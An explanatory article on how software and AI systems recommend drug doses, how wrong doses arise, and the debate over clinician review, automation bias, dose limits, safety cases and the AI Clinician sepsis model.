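# AI drug-dosing recommendations: staged introduction, clinician override and the standards that apply

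## How software arrives at a dose, and how a dose goes wrong

Drug-dosing software produces a dosing recommendation for an individual patient, which is a specific amount, rate or change of a drug, such as 32 units of insulin a day or a slower infusion of a blood-pressure drug. It is most useful for drugs such as insulin, the antibiotic vancomycin and the anticoagulant heparin, because the right dose varies widely between patients and a wrong dose does harm quickly. Many of these drugs need titration, which means adjusting the dose step by step according to the patient's response. Some programs only do arithmetic that a nurse could do on paper, while others derive doses from the records of thousands of earlier patients.

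A clinician can adopt a dosing recommendation or override it by changing or rejecting it. People disagree about how much safety should depend on the clinician. Some regard the clinician's review as the main safeguard. Others think the software should be unable to show an unsafe dose, and still others would withdraw human review as evidence of safety accumulates. Each position depends on assumptions about how a wrong dose arises and who can notice it.

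Computer-aided dosing is about as old as the hospital computer. Around 1970, Roger Jelliffe in Los Angeles and Lewis Sheiner in San Francisco wrote programs that calculated doses of the heart drug digoxin. Sheiner's program revised its estimate after a laboratory measured the drug in the patient's blood. Later in the 1970s, machines began to measure the patient and adjust the dose automatically. The Biostator did this for insulin, and a controller at the University of Alabama did it after heart surgery for nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure. Order-entry systems, in which doctors prescribe on a screen, then brought automatic dose calculation to ordinary wards. Software that learns doses from past patients' records is more recent. The best-known example is the AI Clinician of 2018, which proposed fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis.

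### Five ways to reach a dose

A fixed protocol is a set of rules that people wrote in advance. GlucoTab, an Austrian program for hospital wards, applies one. According to *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart*, it calculates a first daily insulin total from the patient's age, kidney function and weight. Half is long-acting (basal) insulin and half is rapid-acting (bolus) insulin before meals. The program then revises the total using the last 24 hours of blood glucose readings. Revision rules can be as simple as raising or lowering the daily total by 10–20%, with a review every 24 to 48 hours, which is one option in *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients*, a position statement from the Brazilian Diabetes Society. With a fixed protocol, the same inputs always give the same dose, and anyone can check it by hand. Whether this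 counts as AI depends on the definition. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of seven randomised trials by Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), excluded systems that only apply fixed rules.

Bayesian dosing starts from a pharmacokinetic model, a set of equations for how a body distributes and clears a drug. Vancomycin is the usual example, because too little fails to cure the infection and too much can damage the kidneys. Gundlach, Kunkel and colleagues (2026), in *Model-informed AUC-guided dosing for parenteral vancomycin in critically ill patients*, describe its use in a German hospital. The target is an area under the curve (AUC), the blood concentration added up over 24 hours, of 400 to 600 mg·h/L. Once doses are regular, the relation is simple:

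AUC = daily dose ÷ clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body frees of the drug each hour. Take an invented patient whose age, weight and kidney function suggest a clearance of 4 litres an hour. A daily dose of 2,000 mg would give an AUC of 500. Then a blood test comes back higher than the model predicted. In simplified form, the software now looks for the patient values (clearance and distribution volume) that make this sum as small as possible:

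Σ (measured level − predicted level)² / σ² + Σ (patient's value − typical value)² / ω²

σ² represents measurement error and ω² represents how much patients differ from one another. A single doubtful blood test therefore moves the estimate a little, and several consistent ones move it a lot. If the final estimate is 3 litres an hour, 2,000 mg would give an AUC of 667, and the recommendation falls to 1,500 mg.

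Better dose calculations do not guarantee better patient outcomes. Gundlach and colleagues found acute kidney injury in 27.8% of 216 patients before the hospital adopted the method and in 14.0% of 57 patients afterwards. After they matched patients on kidney function, other drugs and similar factors, the difference was no longer significant (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 1.9). The interval is wide enough to be consistent with either a real benefit or no benefit.

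Supervised learning replaces the equations with examples. Developers train the software on many past cases, adjusting it until its output comes close to the doses that clinicians prescribed. For a man with a glucose of 14 mmol/L before breakfast on 20 units of basal insulin, it might propose 22, because clinicians chose that dose for similar patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* that this method assumes the experts' performance was optimal. If the experts habitually prescribed too little insulin, the software will also recommend too little.

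Reinforcement learning aims to do more than imitate past dosing decisions. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts in clinical terms. The state is the patient's condition at a given moment, the action is a treatment such as a dose, and the reward is a number that scores what follows. The software learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximises the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It can therefore choose a dose that leaves glucose slightly high at bedtime if that makes the night safer.

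Software cannot learn by trying out insulin doses on patients, so Wang and colleagues first built a simulated patient. Using the records of 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai, they trained one model to predict glucose up to a day ahead and let a second model practise doses on it. They added supervised learning to keep the doses within the range that clinicians used. The simulation was rough. Its predictions missed the measured glucose by 2.13 mmol/L on average, and the whole target range, 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L, is only about 6 wide. Even so, the system's doses for 40 patients differed from an expert panel's choices by 1.18 units on average, compared with 0.95 for senior physicians and 1.46 for junior physicians. But large errors barely change such an average if they are rare. If one dose in a thousand were 40 units too high, the average error would rise by only 0.04 units.

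A language model, the technology behind chatbots, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. If a doctor asks for a starting dose of insulin for an 80 kg man, it may write "32 units" because similar sentences were common in its training text, or it may write out the multiplication first. Developers can also connect it to a calculator or a drug reference. Without such a connection, nothing ensures that the number comes from a formula, and a wrong dose reads as fluently as a right one. Language models also supply inputs to other dosing systems. Wang and colleagues used one to extract 40 kinds of symptom from doctors' notes, with an average F1 score (which combines missed and false findings) of 94.5%. Any extraction errors become wrong inputs to the dosing model.

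### Advice, default and automatic action

Any of these methods can be used in a system that only advises or in one that doses by itself. Software that advises is called decision support, and the clinician makes the final decision. That decision may cover more than one injection. With GlucoTab, for example, the physician confirms the daily total once, and the day's basal and mealtime doses follow from it.

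Software can also act unless someone stops it. An infusion pump might display a new rate and start it after ten minutes if the nurse does not decline. A nurse who does not respond because they are busy with another patient has in effect approved the dose.

A closed-loop system, such as an automated insulin pump, measures the patient and changes the dose without anyone approving each change. A single product can combine this with advice. The Omnipod 5 is a wearable insulin pump that its user controls from a phone. According to the US Food and Drug Administration notice *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, the app adjusts insulin delivery automatically from current and predicted glucose. Its calculator only recommends the size of a bolus, the extra dose at a meal, and the user must confirm it. A product's autonomy therefore needs to be assessed separately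 for each function.

### What goes wrong, and who can see it

An anomalous recommendation is a dose that does not fit the patient, whatever the cause. A clinician at the bedside can see signs of some causes but not of others.

Wrong or outdated input is the most familiar cause of a wrong dose, and body weight is a well-documented example. *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights* (Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016) analysed 1,291 reports from Pennsylvania healthcare facilities between 2008 and 2015. The error reached the patient in 74.8% of reports, though only 11 reports described harm. The recorded weight was too high in 307 reports and too low in 192. Facilities differ in what they report, so these counts do not show how often such errors occur. A correct weight may also fail to reach every system that needs it. In one report, new weights in the electronic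 record never passed to the pharmacy's own system.

Gaps in a patient's drug history are harder to spot than a wrong weight, which a clinician can check against the patient, and they affect any method that uses the patient's response to earlier doses. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* compared the electronic record of 11 continuously infused drugs with recordings made at the bedside. On average, about 31% of a patient's entries agreed. In the table of administered doses, 175 of the 199 errors were missing entries. A Bayesian program that used this table would attribute the child's blood level to a smaller dose than was given, and so misjudge how fast the child clears the drug.

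Recording pounds as kilograms is an input error that multiplies the recorded weight by 2.2. Bailey and colleagues found 300 reports of confusion between the two units. In one, a physician entered 160 pounds as 160 kg for a patient who needed alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots. The pharmacy prepared 90 mg, and the nurses missed the error because they verified the dose against the same wrong weight. By the time someone noticed, the patient had received about 81 mg instead of 65, and then bled into the chest. The figures match the usual stroke regimen of 0.9 mg per kilogram, up to a maximum of 90 mg. Without that maximum, the dose for 160 kg would have been 144 mg, so the limit probably kept the overdose from being much larger.

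A patient unlike the training data can receive a wrong dose even when every input is correct. Wang and colleagues excluded patients on glucocorticoids, steroid drugs that raise blood glucose, and their patients had no acute illness or surgery, so a surgical patient on steroids would be unlike anyone they studied. About 92% of their patients were Han Chinese, and all ate standard hospital meals. Bayesian dosing can also predict drug levels that are far off if its population model does not represent the patient. Ekkelboom, Hobart and colleagues note in *Impact of Sampling Strategy and Population Model on Bayesian Estimates of Vancomycin* (2025) that validation studies of Bayesian vancomycin software include too few patients with a body mass index of 40 or more. The clinician can see that a patient takes steroids or is very obese, but cannot tell whether the training data included such patients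 unless the manufacturer discloses it. The FDA's database of device incidents has no information on risks from unrepresentative training data, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*.

A badly chosen objective is harder still to detect, because each dose can look reasonable at the bedside and the fault emerges when someone compares outcomes across many patients. Suppose a developer rewards software for each glucose reading between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L and for no other. A reading of 3.7 then earns the same reward as one of 1.7, so the reward doesn't steer the software away from the lower reading, although the first calls for a glass of juice and the second can cause a coma. Perera and colleagues warn of rewards that do not match the goals of care, and of policies that look better than current practice in simulations on past data but may only imitate its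 flaws.

Some software faults are easy for users to see, while others are hidden. In the Omnipod 5 recall, the Android app ignored a decimal point that the user typed first, so ".2" became 2 units and ".20" could become 20. The FDA counted 28,919 affected devices in the United States, two reported injuries and no deaths. The confirmation screen showed the wrong number, so an attentive user could catch it. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) describes a later fault in an iPhone app, with 174,013 units on the market, that could duplicate a digit if the user magnified the field while typing. This fault could affect a bolus or the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio from which the app calculates boluses. An error in that stored ratio would distort later doses without making their confirmation screens look unusual.

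### An 80 kg patient recorded as 180 kg

This example uses round numbers for illustration and is not clinical advice. A ward starts insulin at 0.4 units per kilogram of body weight a day, so an 80 kg patient gets 0.4 × 80 = 32 units a day. On admission, someone types the patient's weight as 180 kg instead of 80 kg, and the software proposes 0.4 × 180 = 72 units.

For this patient, 72 units is 0.9 units per kilogram. *Hospital diabetes management (Update 2026)* (2026), a German-language guideline, gives a usual starting dose of 0.3 to 0.5 units per kilogram, or 0.2 to 0.3 for people over 70 or with poor kidney function. It associates starting doses above 0.6 to 0.8 with up to three times the risk of hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose. Entering the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms would have done nearly as much damage, since 80 kg is 176 pounds. The mistake can be caught at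 several points between data entry and the patient receiving the dose.

1. At entry, the system can compare the new weight with the last one. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a hospital system, designed with children in mind, that warns of a change of about 10%. A jump from 80 to 180 would set off such an alert, provided that the record holds an earlier weight. For a new patient it may not, and a simple range check may let 180 kg pass because some adults weigh that much.

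2. At calculation, the software can test the dose against a limit. A limit per kilogram is useless here, because the software divides 72 by the same wrong 180 and gets an unremarkable 0.4. A limit on total units could work, and so could a comparison with the insulin that the patient took at home. If it is a hard limit, the user cannot pass it. A soft limit only warns.

3. At confirmation, the physician sees 72 units. If the screen also shows 180 kg and she has examined the patient, the mismatch is plain. If it shows only "0.4 units/kg", the recommendation looks like standard practice.

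4. In the pharmacy, a pharmacist who recalculates from the recorded weight also gets 72. Bailey and colleagues describe a premature baby of 0.58 kg whose nurse entered 6 kg and corrected it within a minute. The pharmacy still dispensed potassium for 6 kg, and a double check before administration did not stop it. The baby's heart slowed and staff had to resuscitate. A second check helps only if it draws on a second source for the weight.

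5. At the injection, the figure 72 has disappeared. The plan in *Summary of clinical investigation plan for The DIATEC trial*, a Danish trial of hospital diabetes care, shows how a daily dose typically reaches a patient: one part as basal insulin and an equal part spread over three meals. On that pattern the nurse gives 36 units of basal insulin and 12 with each meal, where 16 and about 5 would have been right. Neither number is absurd on a diabetes ward. The nurse does have the patient in view, and *Safety Stories* (2018), another Pennsylvania publication, notes that astute clinicians often recognise a weight that is wrong by a factor of two. It still calls reliance on their vigilance "an insufficient strategy".

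6. The patient or a relative may object, above all someone who has injected 30 units a day for years. Staff have to act on the objection. In one of the Pennsylvania reports a mother remarked that 21.7 kg did not seem right for her child. Staff recorded it anyway, and the child turned out to weigh 39.8 kg.

If all of these fail, the patient's glucose falls, and monitoring can catch the error only after the overdose has begun to act. Bailey and colleagues describe an insulin case in which staff had only an estimated weight of 85 kg for a patient who weighed 66 kg. Glucose dropped steeply, from about 27 to 8 mmol/L, and staff turned the infusion off, then had to restart it. The reporter thought the weight error may have contributed. For the patient in the example, routine titration would correct the dose slowly. Cuts of 20% take the daily total from 72 units to 57.6, 46.1, 36.9 and then 29.5,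 so getting below 32 units takes four cuts, or eight days at one cut every 48 hours. A clinician who saw a dangerously low reading would cut faster. But reducing the insulin doesn't correct the weight of 180 in the record, and the next weight-based drug, such as heparin, will be dosed from it.

Giving the software more autonomy removes some of these checks. If it acted unless stopped, the physician could object to a dose but would no longer have to confirm it. If it acted alone, the physician, pharmacist and nurse could no longer catch a dose based on the wrong weight, leaving only the entry check and the limit on total units to stop it. However, a closed-loop system reads glucose every few minutes, whereas GlucoTab's users enter it four times a day. The closed-loop system can therefore reduce insulin while glucose is still falling, although long-acting insulin already under the skin keeps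 working.

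## The case for the clinician as the main safeguard

The software advises but a licensed clinician decides, and the clinician can learn things at the bedside that the record lacks. For example, the patient may have vomited an hour ago, be too confused to eat lunch, or admit to skipping half of the tablets at home. Supporters of relying on clinicians argue that doctors and software tend to fail for different reasons, so few wrong doses will get past both, even if doctors don't calculate better than software.

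Records can lack much of this information. Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues (2026), in *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, trained a model on records from a specialist clinic to choose between diabetes drugs, though not their doses. Their evaluation did not account for whether patients took the drugs, changed their lifestyle or stopped treatment. In such data, a man whose glucose stays high because he doesn't take his tablets looks the same as a man whose tablets don't work, but a doctor can ask him whether he is taking them.

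The same study gives some reason for caution about how much this knowledge improves decisions. Clinicians strictly followed the guidelines in 37 of 256 treatment regimens, and 20 of those 37 (54%) met the targets for both glucose and weight, compared with 111 of the other 219 (51%). If clinicians departed from the guidelines mainly because they knew something useful, one might expect those regimens to do better. But they may have departed more often for patients who were harder to treat, and 37 regimens are too few to detect anything but a large difference.

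### What the professional bodies ask for

In psychiatry, much of the evidence for a prescription comes from conversation. The American Psychiatric Association's (APA) policy page *AI Prescribing Blog* (2026) argues that questionnaires and algorithmic decision trees have difficulty capturing mood, cognition and social context. It gives the example of bipolar disorder, which can overlap with borderline personality disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder and takes observation over time to distinguish from them. A misdiagnosis can lead to the wrong dose, because raising an antidepressant may help a patient with depression but provoke mania in one with bipolar disorder. The APA describes AI as a support for clinical judgement, not a replacement for it. However, it asks for human oversight only of "higher-risk prescribing decisions", which it does not specify, and it accepts carefully designed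 pilots.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, reports that its delegates adopted a principle in June 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. They also directed the association to seek laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI, including AI that prescribes. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that such tools would have to work with the physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction. A March proposal, the AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), was stricter and sought model legislation declaring that AI will not be used as a prescriptive substitute for a physician. The June wording is looser because a physician can direct a closed-loop insulin pump without approving each change it makes.

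On 13 October, the AMA released a framework for AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", and reports that it allows oversight to change as evidence and risk change. In November, AMA delegates adopted the position that AI may assist at the treating physician's direction but cannot hold a licence, according to *Ten AI uses in anesthesia. Two are ready for cautious use* (2026), from Loading Dose AI, a newsletter for clinicians. The two positions are compatible if a physician stays in charge of the patient's care while the amount of checking varies, which is a weaker requirement than approving every dose. The AMA represents physicians, who have a stake in the question, so its policies are better evidence of what physicians want than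 of how well their review works.

Pharmacists' bodies want a role for their own members. In *Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice*, the International Pharmaceutical Federation (FIP) states that pharmacists must always supervise and validate any AI process related to health care, on the grounds that AI systems can produce false information, lack context and cannot verify their own output. This is the strictest wording of the group, but "validate" could mean testing a product before the hospital adopts it or checking each dose it proposes. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists wants pharmacists to lead the design and validation of AI tools instead of using them passively, according to HCN's *ASHP Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacy*, a summary of the society's 2025 statement. That goal looks distant, since only 37% of health systems report that they are ready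 to validate AI tools, according to the same summary.

### From recommendation to decision

A hypothetical patient weighs 90 kg. He received 40 units of insulin yesterday, and his glucose ran somewhat high. This morning the software recommends 44 units, half as basal insulin and half spread over three meals. To decide whether to override that dose, the doctor can compare it with four things.

| Compared with | What the doctor finds | What the comparison can reveal |
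|---|---|---|
| Her own estimate from the chart | About 44 units | A fault in the software's calculation |
| The last dose | 40 units, so a rise of 10% | A sudden jump, such as a misplaced decimal point |
| The usual range | 0.49 units per kilogram, which is ordinary | A dose far outside normal practice, if the weight is right |
| The patient's condition | He has been vomiting and cannot eat | A dose that fits the record but not the patient |

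Only the last comparison shows that the dose is dangerous. Mealtime insulin without a meal can cause hypoglycaemia, and yesterday's readings would not have shown that risk. Software could make the second and third comparisons, probably more reliably than a tired doctor. The clinician's distinctive contribution is the fourth comparison, along with any part of her own estimate that doesn't come from the chart.

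She could accept the 44 units unchanged, or she could change the dose, for example by giving basal insulin, perhaps at a lower dose, and withholding the mealtime doses until he eats. She could also reject the recommendation and write her own plan. Asking a senior colleague makes sense if she can see that the dose is wrong but doesn't know the right one. Somebody has to decide what the patient receives while she waits for an answer, so a workable system lets her put the dose on hold.

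Then she records the reason, for instance "vomiting, not eating". The nurse on the next shift needs this information, and the software may need it too. The program will base tomorrow's dose on a day when the patient received perhaps 20 units and had normal glucose. If it has no field for missed meals, it may treat 20 units as enough for him and recommend too little once he is eating again.

If a patient's condition changes after the doctor confirms a dose, someone else may have to decide whether to give it. If the doctor confirms 44 units at eight and the vomiting starts at eleven, the nurse due to give the lunchtime insulin has to stop it. With GlucoTab, one confirmation covers the whole day's doses, so the software would not necessarily prompt the doctor to review them again.

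Recorded reasons also let a hospital learn from its overrides, but they cover only the doses that someone questioned. The AMA's *Resolution 5 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal from April, would have hospital medical staff meet regularly, for example weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations, including those whose doctors accepted a wrong dose and so recorded no override.

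### Design choices that shape the review

A screen can ask the clinician to enter her own dose before it shows the software's. For the 80 kg patient recorded as 180 kg, a doctor who has the real patient in mind might enter about 32 units and then see 72, a difference that needs explaining. If she sees 72 first, she may consider only whether the patient can tolerate it. Entering her own dose doesn't help if she uses the weight on the chart, because she will also arrive at 72. It also takes time. At a minute per entry, a doctor with 20 patients on insulin would spend about 20 minutes a day on it. And she may keep her own dose when the software's is better. A hospital could limit the requirement to first doses and large changes, but then the vomiting patient's 10% increase would not be covered.

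Filling in the recommended dose by default makes accepting it the easiest action. The log entry is then the same whether the doctor spent two minutes checking the dose or didn't check it at all. An empty field makes her type the number herself, but retyping can introduce errors, as when the Omnipod 5 lost a decimal point. A reasonable compromise is to fill in the dose automatically and show the patient's weight, last dose and recent glucose readings beside it, so that she can check it before confirming.

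If clinicians must give a reason only for overrides, accepting a recommendation becomes quicker than rejecting it. Suppose acceptance takes five seconds and an override takes forty, because the doctor must choose from a menu and type an explanation. On a busy morning that difference favours acceptance, and clinicians in a hurry will pick whichever menu item is quickest. The design can reduce this effect by letting the doctor stop the dose at once and explain later. It could also ask for a reason when the doctor accepts an unusually large change, so that accepting isn't always quicker.

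A pharmacist's second check adds less when it relies on the same information as the doctor's. Suppose a hospital has 100 wrong doses and the doctor catches 80. If the pharmacist independently catches 80% of the remaining 20, four get through. But if 15 of those 20 come from a wrong weight in a record that both of them use, the pharmacist will miss those 15 too. Even if the pharmacist catches four of the other five, 16 get through. The pharmacist may well have information the doctor lacks, such as the dispensing history or details from a call to the patient's usual pharmacy. But a pharmacist doesn't have time to check each change to an infusion that a nurse adjusts every few minutes.

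Finally, the designers have to decide what happens if nobody responds to a recommendation. If silence counts as approval, the clinician is no longer the main safeguard when she is busiest. Withholding the drug until someone answers can also cause harm, because a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill, and stopping a blood-pressure infusion can make the pressure collapse. Continuing the last dose is often the better fallback, though not for a patient whose glucose is already falling. For the clinician to remain the main safeguard, an unanswered recommendation should go to a second named person within a set time, and the fallback should suit the drug.

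### What the review needs in order to work

A doctor who spends two minutes reviewing each of 20 recommendations needs 40 minutes of the morning, which a hospital can plan for. A closed-loop pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day for one patient, too many for anyone to review individually. A clinician can still choose the target, set the limits and watch for trouble, but she is then supervising a device rather than deciding doses. The case for the clinician as the main safeguard is therefore strongest for decisions made a few times a day.

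The reviewer also needs enough skill to calculate a dose without help, and routine use of the software may weaken that skill. A junior doctor who has only ever confirmed insulin doses will find it hard to work out the right one when the software wrongly recommends 72 units. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) makes preserving "independent clinical expertise" a duty of the profession, because judgement and oversight depend on it. The framework leaves the method to educators. Having trainees enter their own dose before they see the software's would be one way to keep them in practice, which is a reason to use that design even where it catches few errors.

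The hardest condition to meet is that the clinician has information independent of the software. The AMA's June policies call for decision support that physicians can understand and evaluate, and Henry mentions that a tool might disclose its data sources and the grading of its evidence. US device law similarly tests whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. An explanation that shows the patient's recorded weight helps only if the doctor can check it against the patient, a scale or a relative's account, which a doctor approving doses from an office across the hospital cannot do.

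The clinician must also be free to refuse a recommendation. The AMA's November policy seeks laws to protect physicians from liability if they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy doesn't itself provide that protection, and it concerns physicians, whereas the person who stops the lunchtime insulin is often a nurse. The nurse needs a hospital rule that lets her withhold a dose first and discuss it afterwards, and a manager who doesn't treat a high override rate as poor performance.

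### Deference to a machine that is usually right

The main objection is that reviewers may stop checking recommendations even when they have the time, skill, information and authority to do so. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against one's own judgement or the evidence. FIP warns against over-reliance on technology and asks policymakers to prioritise pharmacists' professional judgement. Neither the AMA framework nor the APA page gives a figure for how often clinicians catch a wrong dose, but researchers have studied this in simulations.

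A doctor may defer to the software for good reason rather than out of laziness. Suppose the software is wrong once in 200 recommendations, and a doctor's own estimate from the chart is wrong once in 10. If their errors are independent, only the doctor is wrong in about 9.95% of cases and only the software is wrong in 0.45%, so when they disagree, the software is right about 22 times out of 23. A doctor who notices this pattern will learn to defer, and her patients will benefit on average, but she will also defer in the roughly 1 in 23 disagreements where she is right.

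Defenders can answer that a good override rests on a fact that the clinician can name and the software didn't have, not just on a difference between two numbers. The odds of 22 to 1 apply to a doctor who has only the chart, so they don't apply if she also knows that the patient is vomiting. On this view, clinicians should override the software when they can say what is wrong with a dose, and follow it when they merely feel that the dose is a little high. Asking for a reason would help them tell the two situations apart, although it takes extra seconds.

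This answer depends on the doctor still looking for such facts, and better software gives her less practice in finding them. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong, a doctor who reviews 20 a day encounters an error about every ten working days. If one in 10,000 is wrong, she encounters one every 500 working days, or roughly every two years. She would have to examine patients just as carefully on all the days between, without finding an error. The answer also fails when the software's objective is badly chosen, because she then has no fact about any single patient on which to base an objection. Her review therefore cannot be the main safeguard against such a fault.

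## The case for making the dose safe before anyone sees it

Reviewers at the bedside can't see several kinds of fault, including a badly chosen objective, and safety engineers expect people to miss some of the visible ones too. They treat human review as a weak last barrier. They prefer to remove a hazard from the design, guard against it where they can't, and rely on warnings and vigilance only for what is left. ISO's risk-management standard for medical devices ranks protective measures in the same order. Hospitals applied this thinking to concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart if someone injects it undiluted. Many removed the vials from general wards instead of relying on nurses to read the label every time.

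If an 80 kg patient is recorded as weighing 180 kg, a safe design would keep the resulting 72-unit dose off the screen, regardless of who was reviewing it. Engineers can also test a dose limit on thousands of past cases before any patient depends on it, which they can't do with a doctor's attention, and the limit works the same at any hour.

### Limits on infusion pumps

Hospitals already use this approach in "smart" infusion pumps. The nurse selects a drug from a library stored in the pump and enters a rate. The pump then compares the rate with soft and hard limits for that drug and ward, according to the study protocol *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* reports that in 2002 the US safety organisation ECRI made this software a condition for recommending a pump.

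Suppose a pump has a soft limit of 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute for a blood-pressure drug and a hard limit of 2, and the nurse means to enter 0.1. If she types 10, the pump blocks the entry. If she types 1, it warns her, but she can still go ahead. If she types 0.4, the patient gets four times the intended dose and the pump gives no warning, because 0.4 is an ordinary rate for other patients.

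This weakness probably explains why the evidence on pumps looks contradictory. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review, cites a two-year study in adult intensive care in which the pumps prevented 1,136 errors, 74 of them among the most dangerous. The ECLIPSE protocol cites a hospital-wide check of ordinary pumps that found 37 wrong rates, or 8% of all infusions, and 14 wrong drugs. The researchers who did that check estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors. Both findings can be true because a count of prevented errors includes only rates that crossed a limit, whereas an inspection also finds wrong rates that look normal. A pump linked to the electronic prescription could catch more errors by comparing the rate with the patient's order.

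Limits also fail if people work around them. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that nurses in one neonatal unit ran 11–16% of infusions in a basic mode with no dose limits, partly because the pump library lacked many of the fluids they were using. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how another neonatal unit's limits were tested before they were switched on. Researchers programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, of 1 kg and 3.5 kg, with rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high and with the rates of two drugs swapped. They took these test cases from the unit's own error reports. Wrong infusion rates figured in only 21 of the unit's 601 reported medication errors, so even perfect limits would not have prevented most of the reported errors.

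### From a clinical hazard to evidence about a model

A committee can write down a pump's limits drug by drug, but for software that has learned its doses from records, developers must first define what counts as an unsafe dose and then show how often the model recommends one. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a method for this. The method leads to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For software that recommends blood-pressure drugs, the six stages of AMLAS might run as follows.

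1. Scoping: engineers and clinicians name a hazard, such as low blood pressure that nobody treats until organs fail, and work out how the software could contribute to it.
2. Requirements: they turn the hazard into something measurable. If mean blood pressure is below 55 mmHg, for instance, the software must not recommend withholding both drugs and fluids.
3. Data: they check that the records include enough patients with such low pressures, from hospitals like the one that will use the software.
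4. Learning: developers train the model to meet the requirement and document their choices.
5. Verification: on data that played no part in development, testers count how often the model breaks the requirement.
6. Deployment: they connect the model to the hospital's systems and test what happens if, say, the pressure sensor slips off.

A failure at any stage can send the developers back to an earlier one. The method is valuable because it links the stages, so if a regulator asks why the figure is 55 mmHg, or what evidence shows that the model complies with it, the answer should be on file.

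In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues allow developers to take account of a person who oversees the software, such as a clinician, as long as they also consider automation bias. Suppose a hospital will tolerate one harmful dose in 100,000. If clinicians catch 90% of unsafe recommendations, the software may make one unsafe recommendation in 10,000. If they catch half, it may make only one in 50,000. A developer who relies on clinicians therefore needs evidence of how often they catch errors, just as for any other component.

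High accuracy is not enough for a safety case. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, NHS Digital's companion to AMLAS, warns that a model can score very well overall and still fail on rare conditions that its data barely covered. It recommends involving clinicians from the start and using structured prompts, such as "what if" questions, to find hazards. AMLAS takes the list of system hazards and the acceptable level of risk as given, so if a hazard is missed at the beginning, the model can pass every later stage and still be dangerous.

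The method also fits some kinds of software better than others. It was designed mainly for supervised learning, where testers can compare each output with a right answer. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for reinforcement learning, where an action may look harmless on its own but be part of a dangerous sequence. The paper tests the adapted method on a simulated delivery vehicle, not a medical system.

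### The AI Clinician and its critics

The AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, shows how hard it is to judge such software before anyone uses it. In sepsis, an infection leads to organ failure and often to a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little of either can leave organs without enough blood, but excess fluid collects in the tissues and excess vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. Doctors disagree about the right balance, so the software has no agreed answer to copy.

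In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to this problem in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study that built a display for the model, describes the design. An algorithm sorted patients' measurements into 750 groups, or states. For every four-hour period, the model used the patient's state to choose one of 25 actions, which combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. Its reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given.

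Nobody had treated patients according to these recommendations, so the researchers estimated the results from old records. This is off-policy evaluation, which means judging one policy on data that a different policy produced. Their version, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the software would have done:

weight of a patient = product, over all decisions, of (probability that the software chooses the dose given ÷ probability that doctors choose it)

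value of the policy = Σ (weight × patient's outcome score) ÷ Σ weight

Few patients receive the recommended doses for long. Suppose doctors gave the recommended dose half the time and each patient's record contains 14 decisions, roughly the average in the AI Clinician's data. If agreement on each decision were independent of the others, one patient in 2¹⁴, or 16,384, would match throughout. In practice, agreement comes in runs, and the software's policy can include some randomness so that a mismatch doesn't reduce a patient's statistical weight to zero. Even so, a small group of patients can determine much of the result. These patients may also have been less ill initially, in ways that the records don't show.

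Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, challenged the results. They found, among other things, that a policy of giving no drugs at all usually scored higher than the doctors' actual treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was to be expected, because the method judges the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They said the AI Clinician did not benefit in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

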